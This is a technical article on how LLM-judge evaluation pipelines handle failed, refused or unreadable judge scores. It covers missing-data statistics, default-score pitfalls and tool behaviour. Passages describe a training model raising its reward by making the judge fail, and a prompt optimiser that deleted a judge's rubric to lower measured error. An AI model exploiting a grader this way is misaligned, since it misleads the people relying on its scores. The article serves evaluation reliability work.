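Even a request for a single number sometimes fails. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven older judges rate answers from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. They prompted each judge to write only one whole number, and the program cut replies off at 16 tokens. The program rejected replies that had no whole number, a whole number outside the range, or several whole numbers with no way to tell which was the score. The last four columns of the table break down each judge's failures by type.

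| Judge | Calls with no valid score | Verbal grade | Off the scale | Range | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |

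GPT-4.1 failed least often, and when it did fail, a person could usually interpret its output. A score of "7–8" or "high" still gives some information about the response being judged, unlike some replies that are cut off before the score.

The cut-off column is approximate. For Qwen3-14B, it puts cut-off replies at about 0.85% of all calls (47% of 1.8%), but Xu and colleagues also report that only 0.4% of its replies reached the token limit. The breakdown also covers only the prompt that asked for a bare number, not the one that asked the judge to explain first, which had a limit of 512 tokens.

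### Replies in JSON

Failure rates can be much higher when the judge has to return structured output. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight judges check code comments written by other models in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Each judge received five comments on the same piece of code and had to return JSON that listed the errors in each comment and labelled the comment correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers translated the whole prompt, including the JSON field names, into the language of the comments. They ran the judges at temperature 0 with a 10,000-token limit and tried four versions of the prompt.

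Judging calls failed when the reply contained broken JSON, repeated itself until it hit the length limit, or was a refusal that ignored the required format. Most judges had low failure rates overall, but gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts. LongCat Flash Chat failed more often in every language when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B almost always returned valid JSON, except when it had to reason step by step in Greek. A failure rate averaged over all settings would hide such a case, so evaluators need to count failures separately for each language and prompt.

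With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B also returned valid JSON with empty fields in more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. A program that checked only for valid JSON would have counted these replies as successes. It could even have given them top marks, because an empty list of errors is also the correct reply for a flawless comment. The overall label guards against this because it is never blank in a real judgement.

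If one call asks for five judgements, a single failure loses all five. Splitting a judgement over several calls makes it more likely that part of it will be missing. One of the four prompts that Katzy and colleagues tried used seven calls per item, one for each group of error types. If each call failed 2% of the time, independently, 13% of items would be missing at least one part.

Format failures can also be close to zero when a strong judge is given a simple format. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 at temperature 0 to grade ten models' answers to 48,662 cybersecurity questions, in 486,620 calls. The judge had to return the answer it found in the response, a verdict of correct or incorrect, and one sentence of justification. Its JSON was valid in 100.0% of calls on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% on open-ended ones. No call ended in an API error or an empty reply. The task was easy,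 with two possible verdicts, a short reply, and multiple-choice questions in 85% of the calls. A long explanation with scores on several ten-level scales would be a harder test.

Valid JSON can still contain a wrong verdict. On one set of true-or-false questions, the judge's prompt specified a letter as the answer format, which caused errors that the researchers had to correct before calculating scores. They also kept the judge's failures separate from those of the tested models. In 1,733 calls, GPT-5.4 returned the verdict that the tested model had not committed to a final answer. These verdicts are valid and the answers count as wrong, so a program that recorded them as failed calls would remove wrong answers from the results.

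### The missing scores in the dental-coach study

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* provides the most detailed audit of missing scores. It tested small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were each trained on three amounts of data, and the six resulting models wrote feedback on the same 200 scenarios, producing 1,200 responses. Five judges were asked to score each response on seven metrics, such as correctness and safety, so each judge should have produced 8,400 scores.

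| Judge | Missing scores | Responses missing at least one score | Off-scale scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 137 (1.6%) | 125 (10.4%) | 123 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 (0.6%) | 53 (4.4%) | 671 (8.0%) |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 7 (0.1%) | 7 (0.6%) | 181 (2.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two commercial judges ran through a chat interface and the other three through a program on local hardware, so the zeros may not be comparable with the other figures.

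The off-scale scores had little effect on the judges' averages. Rounding them to the nearest level changed no judge's average on any metric by more than 0.015 on a 0–1 scale. There were fewer missing scores, but rounding could not fix them.

Qwen3.8-27B failed on 0.6% of judging calls but lost 4.4% of responses, because each response needed all seven scores and most of the affected responses lacked only one. The 54 failures affected about 53 responses, as expected if they fell on responses at random. However, instruction following accounted for 25 of the failures, when an even spread across the seven metrics would give about eight. Of those 25, 19 were on feedback from the Qwen3-8B student, which wrote only half of the responses. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.5% of the time.

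Gemma's failures clustered on other metrics, with 57 on correctness and 50 on completeness. It failed to return 4.8% of its correctness scores, three times its overall failure rate. Only the prompts for these two metrics included a reference answer, which made them longer. Gemma's failures were also concentrated in longer prompts, so length may explain much of the difference between metrics.

Gemma also seems to have lost a larger share of the bad responses than of the others. The Qwen3-8B student hit its own output limit on 35 responses, nearly all of which ended in repeated, unrelated or made-up text. Gemma gave no completeness score to five of these 35 (14%), compared with 45 of the other 1,165 (4%). It gave no correctness score to three of the 35 (9%) and 5% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Those of the 35 that Gemma did score got lower marks on both metrics than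 other responses from the same versions of the student. Qwen3.8-27B scored all 35, so these responses can't explain its missing scores.

The researchers reran the missing items at temperature 0 and got the same gaps. They concluded that the judges had trouble processing these particular responses and hadn't simply skipped them. Repeating a call can fix a timeout or a rate limit, but a failure that depends on the input will probably recur unless the prompt, the settings or the judge changes. For each metric, the rest of the analysis used only responses that all five judges had scored, and they warn that the results describe only those responses.

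### Three types of missing data

Whether lost scores distort an average depends on why they are missing. Let $R$ be 1 if a call produces a score and 0 if it fails. Let $Y$ be the score the judge gave or would have given, and let $X$ be everything known about the item apart from that score, such as its language, its length and the system that wrote it. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Scores are *missing completely at random* if every call has the same chance of failing:

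$$P(R=1\mid X,Y)=P(R=1)$$

They are *missing at random* if the chance of failure depends on observed features but, once those are known, no longer on the score:

$$P(R=1\mid X,Y)=P(R=1\mid X)$$

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since such gaps can follow a strong pattern. Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance of failure still depends on the unseen score $Y$ after accounting for $X$.

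Suppose a judge has to decide whether 1,000 responses are harmful. Half are in English and half are in Yoruba. 10% of the English responses and 30% of the Yoruba responses are harmful, so the true rate is 20%. Every verdict the judge returns is correct, but 100 calls fail. The last column averages the measured rates for the two languages, weighting them equally.

| Which calls fail | Coverage | Measured harmful rate | After weighting by language |
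|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all calls | 90% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 20% of the Yoruba calls | 90% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Half of the calls on harmful responses | 90% | 11.1% | 11.5% |

Coverage is 90% in every case, so it can't show which one applies. In the second row, the remaining Yoruba responses are still typical of Yoruba responses, so weighting them properly restores the true rate. In the third row, the remaining responses in both languages are safer than the lost ones, so weighting barely helps.

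Among judging failures, dropped connections probably come closest to the first type. Other technical failures are less random than they look. Timeouts are more likely on long responses, and a rate limit blocks several calls in a row, which may all be for the same system if the program grades one system at a time.

Xu and colleagues argue that excluding failed calls doesn't bias their results. Fewer than 3% of calls failed for any judge, and the mix of failure types was nearly the same for original answers and for versions altered to test the judge's biases. Comparing failure types this way is useful, but it doesn't show whether calls failed more often on weak answers.

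The dental-coach paper describes its missing scores as "not random", which rules out only the first type. The judge, the metric and the prompt length are all observed, so the gaps could still be of the second type. Gemma's scores can't show which type it is because the ones needed are missing, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored every response. If they gave the 125 responses with gaps lower scores than other responses of similar length from the same student, the third type would be more likely.

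### Judges that refuse to grade harmful material

The third type is a particular worry in safety tests, where the judge has to read material that its own training or its provider's filters are meant to block. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found such refusals while testing a small Brazilian Portuguese model. One of their tests was a Portuguese version of MT-Bench with six safety items. The judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six, whatever the response said.

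The refusals were easy to miss because the service returned them with the status code for a successful request and recorded them as refusals only in the field for why the model stopped. As a result, every report the project had produced until then used four items instead of six to calculate the safety average. The team corrected eight of those reports.

The judge refused these two items regardless of the response, so the losses depended on an observed feature, the item. But weighting can't correct for them, because no response to either item has a score. Two models graded by this judge can still be compared fairly on the other four items, but that comparison doesn't cover the two refused items, where the models may differ most.

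Even the comparison on the remaining items would be unfair if the judge's refusals depended on the response. If a model complies with a request for bomb-making instructions, its response contains the instructions, so a filter that reacts to the response would mostly block calls about compliant models. Those models would then look safer than they are. This bias is plausible, but the Portuguese case doesn't show it, because that judge refused regardless of what the response said.

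Evaluators can use responses that people have already labelled to measure whether judging calls fail more often on harmful responses. They would give the judge one harmful and one harmless response to each of 200 requests and compare the failure rates. Because both groups answer the same requests, a difference in failure rates must come from the responses. If 2% of the calls on harmless responses failed and 8% of those on harmful ones did, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

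Switching off the provider's filters, where allowed, removes one source of blocked calls. Berriche and colleagues did this for the two commercial models they tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the cybersecurity questions alone could have triggered the filters. If their GPT-5.4 judge ran with the same settings, that may partly explain why none of its 486,620 calls failed. A judge can refuse even with the filters off, so the program still has to check why each reply ended.

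## What to do with a missing score

In September 2026, Wahi described an early prototype in which an optimiser deleted a judge's rubric and the judge's measured error fell. The judge rated code repositories from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and the optimiser, a second model, repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to the reference labels. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge replied in loose prose with none of the expected fields, so the parser silently recorded a 3 for every quality. Mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, the program selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

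None of the scores behind the 0.92 came from the judge, because its coverage had dropped to zero. The program chose between prompts based only on their error, so the drop in coverage did not affect its choice.

### Why a constant can look accurate

The original judge gave scattered 4s and 5s, and a flat 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores. A constant can even have a lower error than a judge that ranks the items almost perfectly. Suppose the reference scores of 100 repositories are 1 for ten of them, 2 for twenty, 3 for thirty-five, 4 for twenty-five and 5 for ten. A judge scores the 5s correctly and everything else one level too high. It misses 90 repositories by one level, so its mean absolute error is 0.90. A flat 3 misses 45 repositories by one level and 20 by two, so its mean absolute error is 0.85.

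Kappa is 0 for a constant score with any weights, as in the earlier example of a judge that answers 3 to everything. Shuffling identical 3s among the items changes nothing, so the observed and expected penalties are equal. The generous judge has an observed quadratic penalty of 0.90 and an expected one of about 3.0, so its kappa is 0.70.

Kappa would have revealed Wahi's broken prompt, but it is less useful when a prompt breaks only a few replies. Filling in 3s for 5% of the items might lower kappa no more than an ordinary change of wording would, so counting the failures is a more direct check.

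### A middle score for every failure

Let $f$ be the share of calls that fail, $m$ the average of the scores that the judge did return, and $c$ the value that the program fills in. The reported average is

$$(1-f)\,m+f\,c$$

Suppose system A's true average is 4.5 on a 1–5 quality scale and system B's is 4.3. The judge scores all of B's responses but fails at random to score 20% of A's. If each missing score is replaced with a 3, A's average becomes $0.8\times4.5+0.2\times3=4.2$, and B ranks above A even though it is worse. Leaving out the failures would keep A's average at about 4.5, because the remaining 80% are a representative sample of its responses.

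If each missing score is replaced with a 3 and only system A's calls fail, A loses its 0.20-point lead once more than 13% of them fail. If the judge fails on 20% of both systems' responses, A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to 0.16. At that failure rate, the same rule raises a poor system's average from 1.5 to 1.8.

The extra 3s also distort measures of the judge's reliability. Suppose two judges both fail to score the same tenth of the responses and give identical scores to half of the rest. Filling in 3s raises their exact agreement from 50% to 55%. Test-retest agreement also rises if the failures recur, as they did when the dental-coach researchers reran failed calls at temperature 0.

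Calibration suffers because the program mixes real 3s with invented ones. Suppose the judge gives 40 responses a 3, and the program records a 3 for ten more that the judge couldn't score. If people give the first group an average of 3.2 and the second an average of 4.5, a judge score of 3 will appear to correspond to a human average of 3.46. Nobody can correct this later unless the program recorded which 3s were real.

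### When leaving out the failures is worse

Exclusion worked for system A because the failures were random. In another example, a judge rates 100 responses on a severity scale, where 80 deserve a 1 (harmless) and 20 deserve a 5 (severe). The judge returns no score for ten of the severe responses and scores the other 90 responses correctly.

| Treatment of the ten failures | Average severity |
|---|---|
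| True scores, if the judge had returned them | 1.80 |
| Left out | 1.44 |
| Filled in with 3 | 1.60 |
| Filled in with 1 | 1.40 |
| Filled in with 5 | 1.80 |

Excluding missing scores has the same effect on the average as filling in the mean of the other scores. Here that mean is 1.44, although every response with a missing score deserves a 5. Filling in 3s produces a smaller error, but only because 3 is closer to 5. If ten harmless responses were missing their scores instead, exclusion would give an average of 1.89 and filling in 3s would give 2.00, so filling in 3s would be worse.

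Neither rule is safe in general, because the right treatment depends on why the scores are missing. Recording a failed call as missing at least lets analysts choose a treatment later, whereas filling in a 3 assigns a score without evidence and makes the failure indistinguishable from a real 3.

### How far the missing scores could move the result

Every missing score would have fallen somewhere on the scale, which limits the possible damage. If all the missing scores were at the minimum, $s_{\min}$, the average over all intended judgements would be $(1-f)m+f s_{\min}$. If they were all at the maximum, $s_{\max}$, it would be $(1-f)m+f s_{\max}$. The first term cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the width of the bounds is

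$$f\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$$

In the severity example, a 10% failure rate on a scale with a range of 4 gives bounds 0.40 wide, from 1.40 to 1.80. For system A, with 20% failures, the bounds are 3.8 and 4.6. The rival's score of 4.3 is between them, so the claim that A is better depends on the assumption that A's failures were random.

It also helps to calculate what missing scores would change the conclusion. A would tie with its rival if its missing scores averaged 3.5, one point below the rest. Someone who knows why the calls failed can judge whether that is plausible.

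When two systems have the same failure rate, and A's observed average is higher by $d$, the worst case gives A's missing responses the minimum score and its rival's the maximum. With a range of $R$, A stays ahead even then if

$$f<\frac{d}{d+R}$$

To be sure which of two systems is better from a gap of 0.2 on a 1–5 scale, the failure rate has to be below 4.8%. In the dental-coach study, Gemma 4 31B scored the Qwen student trained on the full dataset 0.016 higher than the matching Granite student on correctness, which was scored from 0 to 1. To be sure of that order, the failure rate would have to be below 1.6%, but Gemma failed on 4.8% of all its correctness calls. If it failed that often on both students, the gap would disappear if Qwen's missing scores averaged 0.32 lower than Granite's. That would be a large difference, so the order may well be right, but we can't be sure of it from the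 returned scores alone.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* uses an analysis of the responses that all five judges scored as its check on missing data. For correctness, this left 378 of the 400 responses from the two students. Dropping the same responses for every judge makes the judges easier to compare, but it can't show what the missing scores would have been.

Bounds can be very wide. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, calculated them for a system that turns Japanese care workers' spoken reports into written notes, because some human reviews were missing. A program had planted 69 errors in synthetic notes. Reviewers confirmed 22, rejected 9 and had not reviewed the other 38. They confirmed 71.0% of the errors they reviewed, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.4% to 83.9%. For all 69 errors, the bounds run from 31.9% if the other 38 are all counted as rejected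 to 87.0% if they are all counted as confirmed.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among the reviewed errors, while the bounds account only for the missing reviews. To account for both, an evaluator can subtract a margin for sampling error from the lower bound and add such a margin to the upper bound.

### False precision and multiple imputation

Filling every gap with the same value also makes an average look more precise than it is. Suppose A has 100 responses, the judge scored 80 of them, and those scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard error of their average is 0.078. If a program fills the 20 gaps with the average, 4.5, and then counts 100 scores, it will report 0.063, which is 20% too small. The filled-in scores increase the count without adding any variation. In general, when a fraction $f$ of the scores is missing, filling the gaps with the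 average multiplies the standard error by $1-f$.

Replacing the missing scores with 3s increases the spread here, which widens the interval but centers it on the wrong average, 4.2. The 95% interval would be about 4.03 to 4.37, which excludes the correct average of 4.5.

*Multiple imputation* is the standard statistical remedy for false precision. It fits a model that predicts the missing scores from known facts, such as the system, the response's length and a second judge's score. It then fills each gap several times with values drawn at random from the model's predictions, which produces several complete datasets. The final estimate is the mean of their averages. If the datasets have an average sampling variance of $W$, and their averages vary by $B$, the total variance for $M$ datasets is

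$$T=W+\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

For A's 100 responses, 20 imputed datasets might each give a standard error of 0.070, and their averages might have a standard deviation of 0.035. The combined standard error is then 0.079, almost the same as for the 80 real scores alone. When the imputation model has no useful information about the missing responses, multiple imputation takes more work and only reproduces the result of leaving them out.

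Imputation improves on exclusion when the known facts predict the missing scores. It assumes that the scores are missing at random given those facts and that the prediction model is adequate. The severity example breaks the first assumption. A model fitted only to the 90 returned scores, 80 ones and 10 fives, would fill in a 5 for about one gap in nine. The estimate would again be about 1.44, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 that excludes the true 1.80. A second judge that recognised the ten severe responses could supply the missing information, but the correction would then depend mostly on that judge's scores.

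When judgements are repeated, a missing score can also be replaced with the last valid one. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), agents in a panel revised numerical estimates over many turns, and when an agent's calls kept failing, the program carried its previous estimate forward. This makes a failing agent's estimate look stable, and its neighbours keep responding to an estimate that it never repeated. In experiments where the agents estimated a time of day, the average share of carried-forward values was at most 3.18% in any condition, but it reached 37.87% in one trial with a Qwen model. The researchers left these values out of their main summaries, and putting them back changed none of their main classifications. They note that this check can't show what successful calls would have returned.

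### Zeros, automatic fails and perfect scores

Some programs replace a missing score with the minimum, which is cautious only if higher scores are better. On a quality scale, the minimum makes a system look worse, but on the severity scale above, it makes the system look safer by counting each missing score as the safest possible rating.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts an unknown verdict as a safety failure. It reports the same results when it instead counts unknown verdicts as non-failures or leaves them out. Switching a verdict from failure to non-failure lowers the failure rate, so there must have been no unknown verdicts, or too few to affect the rounded figures. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule is harmless on other data.

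Counting missing scores as failures gives a valid upper bound for one system's failure rate, but it can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a judge finds 5% of system A's responses harmful and returns no score for another 4%, while it finds 7% of system B's harmful and scores every response. The failure rates are then 9% for A and 7% for B, even though A may be the safer system.

In another of Wahi's incidents, an optimiser changed the output format in an agent's prompt from a single JSON object to a list. The agent followed the new format and answered correctly, but the scoring program crashed because it was written to read an object. Depending on the error handling, either the whole run stopped or the prompt received a default pass rate of 0% and the optimiser discarded it.

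Defaults can corrupt the reference labels too. Wahi's team used a program to convert contract reviewers' decisions into labels. If a record lacked a particular string, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. The judge then marked an agent wrong for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

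The opposite default, full marks, can come from dividing by zero. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. If a detector reports no errors, precision is 0/0, and the scorer that Chang and Zhu audited returned 1.0. It also returned 1.0 for recall, the share of real errors that the detector found, when there were no real errors to find. A 1.0 is arguably right for a flawless note, where the detector should report nothing, but the scorer would return the same 1.0 if nobody had reviewed the note or the parser had lost the detector's output. If a detector has a precision of 0.5 on eight notes and two more notes get this default, its average rises to 0.6.

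Chang and Zhu recommend showing "NA" with the numerator and denominator, and recording separately whether there was no error, no review, a parsing failure or no test of that field. They also found that the form reviewers used to add errors had no question about severity, but the program stored every added error as "high".

### Failed judges in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a training program uses a judge's score as a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses that earn high rewards. A default score then affects what the model learns. If a response deserves a reward of $r$, the judge fails on it with probability $q$, and the program fills in $c$, the expected reward is

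$$(1-q)\,r+q\,c=r+q\,(c-r)$$

Whenever the default score $c$ is higher than the score $r$ a response would otherwise get, the model can raise its reward by making the judge fail. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a default of 0.5, a response that would score 0.2 averages 0.35 if it makes the judge fail half the time. A default of zero removes this incentive, which is a good argument for using it in training.

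Recording a missing score as zero can distort training, though. A response that deserves 0.9 but whose judging fails 20% of the time averages 0.72, less than a response that deserves 0.8 and is always scored. If judging calls time out more often on long responses, the model will learn to write shorter ones. Many training methods also compare several responses to the same prompt. If four responses all deserve 0.8 and a dropped connection leaves one without a score, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The average is 0.6, so training discourages the fourth response and encourages the other three, although all four are equally good.

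OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for the company's grading tools, gives a default score of 0 when a model grader returns something other than a number. The tools supply rewards for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own tasks. Users can set the reward range, and the documentation suggests a prompt that returns −1 when an input fails some condition. On a range from −1 to 1, 0 is the middle score, so a response that deserves −1 would gain a full point if the grader did not return a number.

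The reward should depend on why the judge failed to return a score. After a timeout, the program can grade the same response again or leave it out of that training step. If the response caused the failure, for example by repeating one phrase thousands of times, the lowest reward is reasonable. A rising failure rate during training is worth investigating whatever the cause. OpenAI recommends checking whether a model is exploiting a grader by comparing the grader's scores with expert ratings, since a model that has learned to exploit the grader will get high scores from it and low ratings from experts.

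### What current tools do by default

Evaluation tools differ in how they handle failed judges. The table compares OpenAI's graders with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and an evaluation tool from Drupal, an open-source project best known for website software.

| Tool | Result of a failed judgement | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | No score for an unreadable verdict, with the reason stored separately | Left out |
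| OpenAI's graders | 0 for a reply that isn't a number | Pulled towards 0 |
| Drupal's tool | No score, and an error flag on the question | Left out |

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes between failures of the judge and failures of the model under test. If the tested model ignores the required answer format, Inspect marks the answer incorrect and includes it in the average. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the response unscored and does not ask the judge again. In the policy's example of four samples, one response is correct, one is incorrect, one has an unreadable verdict, and the scorer crashes on the last. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, with two scored samples and one unscored. It records the crash only in a separate error record, so the two counts add up to three samples instead of four.

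Repeated runs can also hide missing scores. If Inspect runs a question twice and gets one correct verdict and one unreadable one, it reports a score of 1.0 with nothing unscored, although the records of the individual runs still show the failure.

Inspect can also use a panel of judges. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a grade wins only if more than half of the whole panel returns it, so if one of three judges fails, the other two must agree or the response stays unscored. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until September 2026, Inspect used the most common grade and broke ties by the judges' order in the list.

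The same changelog lists several other silent defaults that the developers removed between August and October 2026. Inspect had counted missing scores as 0.0 in some retried runs. It had also treated the malformed verdict "CI" (C for correct, I for incorrect) as correct. When a judge's final grade was a letter that the instructions didn't offer, Inspect had used a grade mentioned earlier in the judge's reasoning. Two text-comparison scorers had given full marks when the reference answer was empty after clean-up, much as Chang and Zhu's scorer did with an empty denominator.

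Custom scorers can also silently record zeros. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* warns that Inspect converts a label it doesn't recognise, such as "pass", to 0.0 unless the user supplies a conversion rule. Every passing response would then count as a failure.

OpenAI's graders also change scores outside the permitted range to the nearest allowed value. If a judge told to score from 0 to 1 answers 7, meaning 7 out of 10, the grader changes the score to 1, which is full marks. The graders request replies in a fixed format with a numeric field, which should make non-numeric replies rare but doesn't prevent this mistake. Another type of grader runs the user's Python code and returns 0 if the code crashes. OpenAI is now phasing out the graders along with the evaluation and fine-tuning services that use them.

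As an extra safeguard, Drupal's tool doesn't count a question towards a pass if a judge can't run on it. Otherwise, a system could pass on simple automatic checks alone while every judge was offline. If a judge doesn't apply to a question, the tool leaves that judge out without flagging an error.

### A procedure for failed calls

The first step is to store a status in a separate field from the score, so that no number has to represent a failure.

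| What happened | Score to store | Counts in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge returned a permitted score | That score | Yes |
| Judge looked for errors and found none | The score for no errors | Yes |
| Tested model gave an empty or unusable answer | The score that the rubric sets for this | Yes |
| Criterion doesn't apply to the response | None | No |
| Judge refused | None | No |
| Judge's reply was cut off or unreadable | None | No |
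| Request never completed | None | No |

The program should also keep the judge's raw reply, because a better parser may be able to recover a score from it later.

The next step is to retry the failed calls after changing whatever likely caused the failure. A timeout needs a longer time limit, a cut-off reply needs more tokens, and an unreadable reply needs a stricter output format. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* replaced four failed judging trials with new ones run one after another instead of in batches, and gave two of the new trials 180 seconds per request instead of 60. All four replacements worked. A changed prompt may also change the scores, so it is worth running the new prompt on some responses that the original could score.

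The retry has to use the same response. Inspect's setting for retrying after errors can rerun the whole sample, including generating a new answer from the tested model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and half of the judging calls on harmful answers end in an error. If the program generates a new answer after each error until the judge returns a verdict, only 11% of the recorded answers will be harmful. Coverage will be 100%, so the report will show no sign of a problem.

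A second judge can score responses that the first one can't, provided that the evaluator has measured how much their scores differ. In the dental-coach study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the fully trained Granite student an average of 0.730 for correctness, while Gemma gave it 0.927. Replacing 4.8% of Gemma's scores with Sol's would lower the student's average by about 0.009, more than half of the gap between the two students. Both judges should therefore score a shared sample, so that the evaluator can correct for the difference. The same problem arises when an evaluator averages two judges' scores but uses only one when the other judge fails. If one judge scores a point higher than the other, a response with only that judge's score will be half a point too high.

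The shared sample contains only responses the first judge could score, so the offset may differ on the ones it couldn't. Having people grade a random sample of the failures solves this problem. In the severity example, grading five of the ten failures would show that all five deserve a 5. Using 5 as the average for all ten gives 1.80, the true answer. With a failure rate of 1% or 2%, people may be able to grade every failure.

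Reports should give coverage alongside the average for each system and category. After finding that their judge had refused two of six safety items, Menezes and colleagues changed their reports to show the number of scored items behind every average and the number of refusals for each model. They also recommend recording how often the judge refuses each item.

If any failures remain, the evaluator should report the bounds as well as the average of the returned scores. If the bounds don't change the conclusion, that is enough. If they do, the evaluator should also state their assumptions about the missing scores and how different those scores would have to be to reverse the result.

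Recording the errors can be enough when failures are very rare. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, had Claude Sonnet 5 judge answers from a simulated witness that lawyers can practise questioning. When a reply was malformed, their program recorded the error and moved on, without retrying or filling in missing values. In one of their main tests, all 300 cases have a verdict, so the policy lost no verdicts there. However, they didn't separately check that every required field was present, so valid JSON with a missing field could have gone undetected.

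Finally, the evaluator should set a maximum failure rate before the run and stop if the judge exceeds it. As a starting point, the formula for comparing two systems requires a rate below 4.8% to detect a gap of 0.2 on a 1–5 scale without assumptions. The limit should apply to each system separately, since the total can hide a high failure rate on one. Inspect stops at the first error by default, and users can set a tolerance instead. But Inspect doesn't count an unreadable verdict as an error, so evaluators need a separate limit for unscored responses. Otherwise, a judge could return an unreadable verdict for every response without stopping the run.

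An optimiser needs this check before it compares error rates, or it will again find prompts that improve the score by breaking the judge. Wahi's later system tests whether each proposed prompt can still be parsed and keeps the required output format. It rejects any that fail, even if a model reviewing them approves. Wahi lists 13 changes that his automatic checks rejected or reversed, including the deleted rubric. But he says the program had selected the prompt with the deleted rubric and a person caught it, so the list doesn't show that the new check has stopped a similar failure.
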